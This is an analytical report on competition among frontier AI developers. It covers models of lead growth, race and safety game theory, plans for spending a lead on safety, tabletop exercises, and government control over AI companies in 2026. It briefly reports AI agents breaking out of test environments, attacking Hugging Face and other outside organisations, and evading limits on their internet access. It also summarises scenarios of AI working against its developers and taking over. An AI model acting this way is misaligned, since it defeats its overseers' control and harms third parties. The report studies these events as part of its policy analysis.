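Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in deployment. If λₓ and λ_z are negative, each gap would shrink on its own, because the follower imitates and invests. But wide deployment gives the leader experience that improves its AI (β), and better AI leads to more deployment (ρ). The gaps grow if β × ρ is greater than λₓ × λ_z. If both λ are −0.2, then λₓ × λ_z is 0.04. The gaps therefore close when β and ρ are both 0.1 (a product of 0.01) but grow when both are 0.3 (a product of 0.09), even though imitation is equally strong in both cases.

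Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The two blocs converged in 20–24% of runs, depending on the head start and on how quickly investment adjusts. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The choice of ranges explains much of these shares, which are not probabilities. A positive λₓ means that better AI directly speeds up its own improvement, and this is enough to make the gaps grow. Five-eighths of the range for λₓ is positive, and λₓ was positive in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap.

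The length of the head start made little difference to whether the blocs converged. When investment adjusted quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, but the share that converged stayed at 20–22%. This is partly because the model is linear, so the initial size of a gap affects how large it becomes but not whether it grows. Real economies may have thresholds, such as the point at which a follower can no longer afford the next chip factory, and a longer head start could then determine whether the follower catches up.

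In Sytsma's simulations, late resistance to a leader worked much better when AI did not accelerate its own development. The follower could respond once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips and supply chains then prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without self-acceleration, but in only 12% of runs with it. The 93% figure comes from only about 80 runs.

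### Deterrence and sabotage

Military power is a faster route to dominance, and supporters of the doctrine expect AI to provide that power. Amadori and colleagues list possible means, including missile defences, drone swarms and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile, and thinks a leader's advantage would be decisive even against nuclear weapons.

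The leader would have to build those interceptors. *Against racing to AGI* argues that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the important weapons, such as drones. A leader with a brilliant design but no factories has the same problem as the company with $1 trillion of capital, and may have only a few months to solve it.

Nuclear deterrence is also much harder for the leader to overcome than for the follower to maintain, because the follower only has to keep a few working weapons and doesn't have to match the leader's AI. Suppose the follower has 500 warheads and the leader can destroy or intercept 99% of them. Five still get through, which is probably enough to deter an attack. To bring the expected number below one, the leader needs to stop more than 99.8%, and it can't test the whole system in advance.

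Rivals may also act before a lead becomes decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs, because its rivals might be just as helpless against it. They therefore expect states to sabotage any rival that gets close, by cyberattack or, if that fails, by striking its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* likewise predicts sabotage and physical attack from states that fear subservience.

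On the b = 1 curve, an attack that stops the leader for three months wipes out a three-month lead whenever it happens. The advantage removed is 1.25 to 1 early on and 4 to 1 near the end. This gives a follower some reason to delay, but the leader's defences also improve, so a follower that waits too long may lose the ability to attack. The follower also has to know that it is behind. A rival can judge when to strike if the leader's progress is visible and predictable, but a leader that keeps its best models unreleased may pass the dangerous point unnoticed. Secrecy could also lead a frightened government to attack a rival that was not ahead.

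Sabotage therefore makes a decisive lead less likely, but it could start a war between nuclear powers. It is also a weaker check on a lead within one country. An American company can't bomb an American competitor's data centre, although the US government can take over either company.

### Capabilities with a ceiling and without one

The growth equation assumes that capability can increase without limit, but some tasks have a best possible result. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) had argued that cheap "meek" models would catch up with expensive frontier models. Fogelson and colleagues therefore call a measure "meek" if a follower on a fixed budget eventually catches up on it, and "mighty" if the gap never closes. Any measure with an upper limit is meek.

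The same pair of models can show both patterns. Suppose a task has many steps, any mistake ruins it, and the leader makes half as many mistakes per step as the follower.

| Mistakes per step (leader, follower) | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 1% | 95.1%, 90.4% | 138 steps, 69 steps |
| 0.05%, 0.1% | 99.5%, 99.0% | 1,386 steps, 693 steps |

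As both models improve tenfold, the gap between their success rates on the short task falls from 4.7 percentage points to 0.5, while the gap between the longest tasks they can complete grows from 69 steps to 693. A scenario author has to decide whether the source of power in the scenario is more like the short task or the longest possible one.

A lead can stop mattering once weaker systems are good enough for the task. Chess engines keep getting stronger, but a cheap smartphone can already beat any human, so a better engine is no use to someone who only wants to beat people. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangerous abilities work this way, such as guiding a novice through the key steps in making a weapon. Once a model can do that, most of the harm is possible, and developers on small budgets will eventually build models that can do it too. Export controls on chips would then only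 delay a rival.

The outcome of a direct contest between AIs depends on which one is better. Two chess engines may both be far beyond any human, and the stronger one still wins. Fogelson and colleagues call such rewards positional and leave them out of their classification because they depend on the abilities of more than one competitor. If cyberwar is like this, a follower with nearly the same test scores as the leader could still lose every time. Nuclear retaliation is closer to the smartphone case, since a certain level of capability is enough. A leader could therefore dominate one kind of conflict and gain very little from its lead in another.

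Convergence in the long run also doesn't rule out a decisive lead before then, because the gap on a meek measure typically grows before it shrinks. A leader might use that time to take something that a follower can't later copy. Forethought gives the example of space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest during a temporary lead could keep its advantage even after others matched its technology.

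### Are the gaps already widening?

AI has begun to speed up AI research, but there is little evidence that this is widening one developer's lead over the others. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) finds it plausible that AI could now design better AI, and argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

The best evidence of a speed-up is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If Anthropic and OpenAI had been level in October 2025, and OpenAI had then gained the frontier's average of 14 points a year on the ECI while Anthropic gained 1.9 times as many, Anthropic would have led by nearly 13 points in October 2026. Epoch AI had the two companies level. Anthropic's unreleased models may explain some of the discrepancy, but OpenAI had unreleased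 models too. Probably OpenAI has also sped up, or METR's figure is too high. The ECI appears to rise with the logarithm of compute, so a growing ratio of the kind in the formula should produce a widening gap in points, but the gap among the top companies hasn't widened.

Amadori and colleagues also quote a prediction from an Anthropic pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Open-weight models have been only about four months behind on average in 2026, so followers don't seem to have been forced out, though the later cycles have barely begun.

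The signs are clearer for the slower mechanism in Sytsma's model, in which income pays for hardware that brings in more income. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and the company now rents all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, a competitor.

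## How do the number of rivals and the size of the lead affect safety choices?

A developer that delays a model for extra safety tests gives its rivals time to catch up. How long it is willing to wait should depend on how close they are and how much it minds losing to them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this trade-off. Abraham, Kavner and Moon still call it foundational in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), though their own model differs from it in important ways.

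### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it values that at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the others. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

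Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and e is 1. If the leader took every precaution, the follower could win by choosing any safety level below 0.7. So the leader cuts its precautions until the follower can't win even by taking none. That happens at a safety level of 0.3, which equals the leader's lead in capability, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

With e at 0.5, the leader can set its safety level at 0.6 and still win. The follower would have to lower its own level to 0.3 to win, which would give it an expected value of 0.3. It gets the same expected value by letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to take the risk. In general, the leader's safety level is its margin divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

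That formula does not depend on the number of teams. A leader with four followers takes the same precautions as a leader with one if the nearest follower is equally close. More teams still raise the risk because the runner-up is then likely to be closer, as in Hanson's list of factors. With five teams, the leader's average margin over the runner-up is half what it is with two.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, but the effect on the lead depends on which teams do. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. If the top two merge and keep the capability of the better one, the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.5. If the bottom two merge, the lead stays at 0.3, or shrinks if merging makes them more capable than either was alone.

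### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. In the second case, with two teams and e and µ both at 1, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 is 0.01 more likely to win, and winning instead of losing is worth s to it. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then lowering safety only adds risk. The gain (0.01 × s) equals the loss (0.01 × 0.5) when s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams chose full safety, each could expect a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25.

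Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity never lowers the risk, and in this table more teams don't either. But more teams can lower it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

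Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was roughly the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their own models constantly and see their rivals' public scores, though not their unreleased models, so they are somewhere between the last two rows. In that range, more information can raise or lower the risk. In the two-team case with e at 0.5, knowing everyone's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, but with e at 1 and µ at 2, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

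### When a reckless loser is still dangerous

In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions affect safety, so a careful leader makes everyone safe by winning. In the model Abraham and colleagues wrote for RAND, the loser's choice matters too. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c when AGI arrives, whoever builds it. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. They have equal chances of being first if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the careful one has a smaller chance x.

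A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, which makes the gain 16. If c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get by holding back. If c is 30, neither wants to accelerate first, but a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, because it will lose c either way and would be less likely to win if it held back. This is a coordination game, in which holding back is in each country's interest as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

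Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the race to superintelligence is of this second kind, which they call a trust dilemma. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this is true, racing also makes a great-power war, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. Abraham and colleagues don't say how large c is, so their model is compatible with this argument but doesn't support it.

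The two countries in this model are equally strong, but the same arithmetic works for unequal ones. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both were careful and 95% if it alone accelerated, while the follower could raise its own chance from 10% to 20%. Accelerating then gains the leader 4 and the follower 8. Both gains are less than a c of 10, which was too small to stop two equal countries from racing. A large lead therefore reduces the pressure to race in this model too, but here the reason is that speed is less likely to change who wins.

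The models differ on what a careful leader achieves if a reckless follower keeps developing AI. The answer depends on whether the first powerful AI can protect the world from later ones. If it can't, a leader that uses its whole lead to work on safety makes only its own system safe.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, lets rivals attack each other, which the teams in the 2013 model could not do. In his basic game between the United States and China, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding destabilising "wonder weapons", the option of a preemptive strike, or repeated play makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible once he includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate. In all three models, then, rivals are careful only when they face a shared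 danger, but in Root's a larger lead may also invite sabotage.

Repetition can have the opposite effect in the model of Abraham and colleagues. They let countries choose again each round, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in that round. Countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime: C for a careful country whose rival is also careful, and F for one that accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual caution is stable when

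((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

In the example with c at 10, the second bracket is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the payoff per round from caution has to exceed the payoff from acceleration by only 0.67, compared with 6 if the chance is 50%. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI still seems far away.

### Spending months of lead

People who plan for AI companies usually measure the trade-off between safety and speed in months. A leader that is L months ahead can stop for up to L months and still be first, provided its follower doesn't speed up. It can also slow down instead, for example by moving researchers and chips from capability work to safety. Working at half speed for six months shortens its lead by three months.

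Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January that can automate most of its research. It believes its rival will reach the same point on 1 April, so it pauses for two months to study whether the model is trustworthy. If it is right about the rival, it will resume on 1 March with a month to spare. But suppose it learns in mid-January that the rival will get there on 1 February. It then has two weeks of lead left, and if it completes the pause, it will resume a month behind. It could instead cut the pause short or ask the rival to pause too. If the news comes in mid-February, the rival will already have caught up, and only a pause by the rival could restore the company's position without a rush.

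The company could allow for this uncertainty before it pauses. Suppose its model has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe without further safety work, 20% after three weeks of it and 10% after two months. Suppose also that the rival would do no such work, and that only the model that comes first matters. A three-week pause keeps the company ahead even if the rival is only one month behind, and leaves a risk of 20%. A two-month pause would lose the lead to that rival. If there is a 40% chance that the rival is one month behind, the two-month pause leaves a risk of 18% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%), slightly better than the three-week pause. If that chance is 60%, the risk is 22%, which is worse. The longer pause can therefore be the right choice even with a real chance of losing first place, but the calculation is sensitive to an estimate of the lead that companies mostly can't make accurately.

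### What planners assume about the lead

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, wrote a series of "nearcasts", scenarios that assume transformative AI will arrive soon and through methods much like current ones. In them, an imaginary company called Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. It uses the time to test and align its AI and to work out how to deal with less careful developers.

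*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) gives its leader much less time. The fictional American company OpenBrain is about two months ahead of a Chinese rival when it finds evidence that its best AI is working against it. Its Oversight Committee has to decide whether to keep using the AI or slow down. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps using it, the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other ending, according to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), the government centralises computing power and brings outside researchers and oversight into the company. OpenBrain switches to a design that keeps the AI's reasoning readable, so people can catch misalignment as it appears.

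OpenBrain has the same lead when the two endings diverge, so the difference comes from how it uses that lead. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain also gets extra computing power, which can make up for lost time. A company with a two-month lead and no extra computing power might lose that lead if it slowed down.

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a set of recommendations called *AI 2040*. In its preferred course, Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan doesn't rely on anyone having a lead, and Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes it as involving "multiple companies across multiple countries". Developers could therefore be careful even when there are many of them at the frontier, as long as none could secretly go faster.

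The alternatives to Plan A involve less cooperation. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* summarises Plan B as sabotaging China, Plan C as using up part of the lead on safety, and Plan D as racing at full speed. (Plan S is an indefinite halt.) The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes Plan C as a scenario in which a responsible company leads by one to twelve months and its managers are willing to slow down for several of those months. Even so, the roadmap calls an AI takeover "arguably the most likely outcome".

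| Plan or scenario | Who leads | Assumed lead | Use of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's nearcasts | One company | 6 months to 2 years | Testing, alignment, dealing with other developers |
| AI 2027, race ending | OpenBrain | About 2 months | Kept in order to win |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | OpenBrain, with government help | About 2 months | A safer design and outside oversight |
| Plan A | Several companies in several countries | None needed | An agreement provides about ten years |
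| Plan B | United States | Not stated | Sabotage holds China back |
| Plan C | A responsible company | 1 to 12 months | Most goes on a pause |
| Plan D | A company racing at full speed | Not stated | None is deliberately spent |

Under Plan C, the company should by default keep going until its AI can take over both AI research and safety research, then pause and use most of its remaining lead to make sure the AI is fit for the job. Pausing later gets more done because the AI does more of the safety work. The company should keep some of its lead for after the handover, since the AI will also need time to build its successors safely.

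A company with a long lead can also pause earlier. If its security is so poor that China progresses mainly by stealing its models, slowing down early barely shrinks its lead, because China slows down too. The roadmap also considers a company that stops permanently and lets others overtake it, so that it can put all its resources into safety and share the results with them. Greenblatt and his co-author expect chief executives to reject this.

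Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* gives another careful company, Magma, similar advice. Until AI speeds up software research more than about threefold, Magma should scale up aggressively and devote most of its safety resources to preparation. The weakness of this advice is that several companies may follow it. If three companies each believe they are the careful one, all three scale up aggressively and none gains a lead to use later.

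The leads in these plans look long compared with the recent record, in which a typical leading model has held first place for about seven weeks. Seven weeks barely falls within Plan C's range, and no released model has recently led for the six months Karnofsky describes. A company with a better unreleased model may be further ahead, but it can't safely plan to use up that lead unless it knows what unreleased models its rivals have.

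### Exercises with human players

Role-playing exercises put people in the position of the teams in these models. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the longest-running one, a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising. Players form four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its research budget and picks two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and a facilitator then decides the results. The three lead facilitators reviewed 43 games held from September 2020 to July 2024, about 200 hours of play, by answering an outside expert's questions.

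Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the companies generally raced. They report that firms emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams frequently reached transformative AI at the same time, so there was often no single winner. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. Races tended to end with a US bloc and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. This resembles Root's mutual sabotage more than the 2013 model, in which losers accept the result.

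Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. Coordination was difficult and usually happened only when a government imposed it through nationalisation or a partnership with companies. Even then, players struggled to trust each other and often deceived each other.

The 43 games are weaker evidence that players race than their number might imply. The designers built the game around race-like conditions, partly to teach players about catastrophic risk. The results are also the recollections of three people who helped develop it. The main findings don't compare games with different numbers of teams or different starting leads, so they can't show how either affects safety choices.

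RAND's Two Moonshots exercise is closer to an experiment, because the organisers presented the same crisis six times. Participants acted as the principals committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that they first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. An American company then claimed to have crossed the threshold for AGI and asked the government for help.

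The participants disagreed mainly because they held different beliefs about the technology. Those who thought that AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold China back. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. In terms of the model by Abraham and colleagues, participants put different values on A − B and c. The model assumes that both countries see the same values, but here one country's officials disagreed about them.

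Exercises like these can reveal options that a model leaves out, such as theft. They can also reveal what information officials would need but don't have. For instance, participants in Two Moonshots wanted a quick way to find out whether an advantage would last. But the frequency of an outcome in a game shouldn't be taken as its real-world probability, because the organisers choose the lead and the timetable, and facilitators often decide what works. Players may also race more readily than real executives because they don't face the consequences, or less readily if they came because they were already worried about AI.

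### Pauses without a lead

In February 2026, Anthropic added a version of the argument that a lead gives a developer time to spend on safety to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more capable models. The company had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

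This is close to the 2013 result for teams that know each other's capability, in which the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. As an industry-wide rule, it would constrain at most one company at a time, since only one can be significantly ahead. It would have constrained no company in the autumn of 2026, when the top two were level.

Yet both companies paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that it held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations during tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and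 security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent in training got past the restrictions on its internet access. According to the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

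The August pause is an uncertain test of the race models because OpenAI may have thought it was ahead. Its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was about six points above the best public model on the ECI, and OpenAI may not have known how good Anthropic's next model would be. September is a better test because OpenAI could hardly have believed it was months ahead. Anthropic had just released Opus 5.5, which Epoch later scored level with Astra.

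Taken literally, the 2013 model predicts that a leader with no margin takes no precautions, and OpenAI's behaviour contradicts this. But the model assumes that the race ends once and the winner keeps everything, whereas OpenAI was between two releases in a contest where the lead changes every few weeks. Even if all its progress had stopped for the two weeks in August, it would have lost about half a point on the ECI at the average pace. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks after the September announcement and was again close to Anthropic.

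The incidents also hurt the companies responsible for them. In the race models, a disaster harms everyone equally, so a developer bears only part of the harm its recklessness causes. But when an agent attacks another firm, its developer in particular faces investigations and bad publicity, and customers don't want an agent that won't stay within its instructions. Some precautions therefore improve the product, whereas in the 2013 model every precaution slows a team down. Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents could also cause a public backlash and reduce the advantage of moving fast.

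The August pauses also overlapped. If two companies lose the same few weeks, neither gains on the other. There is no sign that they agreed to pause together, but each could see that the other was also in trouble. In September, Amodei called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. If the companies meant it, this lower enmity would allow more safety at any given margin in the 2013 model.

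So the assumptions of the race models mostly don't fit the pauses. The pauses are evidence against scenarios in which companies with close rivals never stop for safety, since some precautions require little sacrifice or bring benefits that make up for it. They are poor evidence about what a company would do if it had to give up several months when it believed the next system would decide the race. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions, and that he cites the Hugging Face attack as an early example. The repeated game of Abraham and colleagues gives some reason to share his worry, because a careful company's earnings before AGI matter less as the chance of AGI in the next round rises. In 2026, those earnings may still have mattered a lot.

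## Do companies or governments control the leading AI?

In June 2026, Anthropic took its newest models offline because of a US government order. In August and September, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause voluntarily. Anthropic was a private company throughout, so describing a scenario's leading developer as "corporate" doesn't specify whether a government could stop it.

### Seven rungs and five tests

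A seven-level scale covers most of the degrees of outside control that scenario authors describe. Five questions distinguish the levels: who owns the computers, who sees new models first, who can block deployment, who protects the weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and who appoints the leadership. Outsiders can often answer these questions from laws, contracts and court records.

| Rung | Owns the computers | Sees new models first | Can block deployment | Secures the weights | Appoints the leadership |
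|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Firm or its cloud suppliers | Firm | Firm | Firm | Owners or board |
| Regulated firm | Firm or suppliers | Firm, which then reports to a regulator | Firm, though a regulator can penalise it afterwards | Firm, to a legal standard | Owners or board |
| Government contractor | Firm or suppliers, perhaps with state machines for secret work | Firm, with the state as an early customer | Firm, though the state can refuse to buy | Firm, with state rules for secret copies | Owners or board |
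| Firm under compelled access or a veto | Firm or suppliers | State, if it demands access | State | Firm, perhaps under inspection | Owners or board |
| Public-private project | Both | Both | Either or both | Firm and security agencies | Both |
| National project | State, or firms under its orders | State | State | State | State |
| Multinational project | Member states or their firms | Member states | A joint body | A joint body and the host state | Member states |

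Government control over an AI developer can increase in several steps without a change of ownership. Belfield's plan for regulating frontier AI first requires companies to tell the government about planned training runs, security measures, large data centres and safety test results. Each duty then becomes stricter, until a regulator approves risky training runs in advance and decides whether a company may release the model. Belfield would make access to advanced chips conditional on compliance, which gives companies a strong reason to cooperate as long as they can't get comparable chips elsewhere.

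The five answers don't have to match. For example, a government that owns none of the computers may still be able to block a release. The order of the lower rungs is also debatable, because a contractor that sells the state one product may have more freedom than a heavily regulated firm that sells it nothing. An author should therefore record all five answers and use the rung as a short label. If only one answer is available, the last is probably the most informative, since a government that can dismiss the chief executive can usually decide the other four matters too.

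### A voluntary system and a compulsory shutdown

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers show the government new models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). It also sets up secret tests run by the National Security Agency. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. The White House had abruptly withdrawn an earlier version when technology executives were already there for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). The final order states that it does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. Formally, American developers still decided when to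 release a model and whether officials saw it early.

In June 2026, the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received an export-control directive on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

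Researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, had reported a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Anthropic replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, the shutdown did little to limit what attackers could do.

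The directive restricted exports, but in practice it worked as a veto on a model already on sale. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this early access did not prevent the conflict. Scenarios should therefore treat early access to a model and the power to block it as separate powers.

Fable returned on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Anthropic had left the model unchanged but added a filter that catches prompts linked to the reported technique and sends them to an older model. It also announced closer cooperation with the government. The Geek's Russian-language article *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* cites Politico as reporting that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look harder for risks, work with officials on new releases and report malicious activity. If that second-hand account is right,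 cooperation that the June order had left voluntary became one of the conditions for Anthropic to get its product back.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's other big confrontation with Anthropic began as a disagreement between a customer and a supplier. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the court's opinion. MeriTalk reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company.

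On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
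| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | 26 March, for Anthropic | 8 April, against Anthropic |
| Main ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, against Anthropic by 2 to 1 |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, request for a rehearing pending |

The Californian judge, Rita Lin, called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). She found it unconstitutional as well as invalid under the statute, because it punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

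The appeals court in Washington reached a different result mainly because FASCSA is broader. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited Claude's refusals to researchers at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, but the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the court also accepted that the department had skipped procedures the law requires before an exclusion, but treated this as harmless error. The dissenting judge thought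 that FASCSA, like the other law, required malicious intent.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

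If the ruling stands, it gives the government a way to punish American companies that limit how it uses their AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that agencies traditionally associated the law with hostile or compromised suppliers. But the Pentagon didn't get Claude on the terms it wanted. Neither designation obliges Anthropic to drop its two prohibitions, and defence contractors may still use Claude in work that isn't for the Pentagon. The dispute belongs on the contractor rung because the government could only stop buying Claude and make its suppliers stop too, and had no compelled access to the model.

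### Where the United States, Europe and China stand

The White House accord of 29 September did little to change outside control of AI companies. Executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the one-page document. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Officials and companies met again on 3 December and set dates in December and January for auditors, controls and board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments lets officials see a model before its release, block the release or choose a company's managers.

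The government may still ask for more. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due by about the start of February 2027.

The EU has clearer legal powers but less control over the leading developers, most of which are American. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based. A developer has to notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. It then has to assess and reduce serious risks and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models and imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.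 It can also order a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

The Act has no general approval step before release, and the Commission can't stop an American company from training a model or selling it elsewhere. Developers that sell in Europe are therefore regulated and face a regional veto after release. The American directive of June had a weaker legal framework, but it took Fable away from users in every country.

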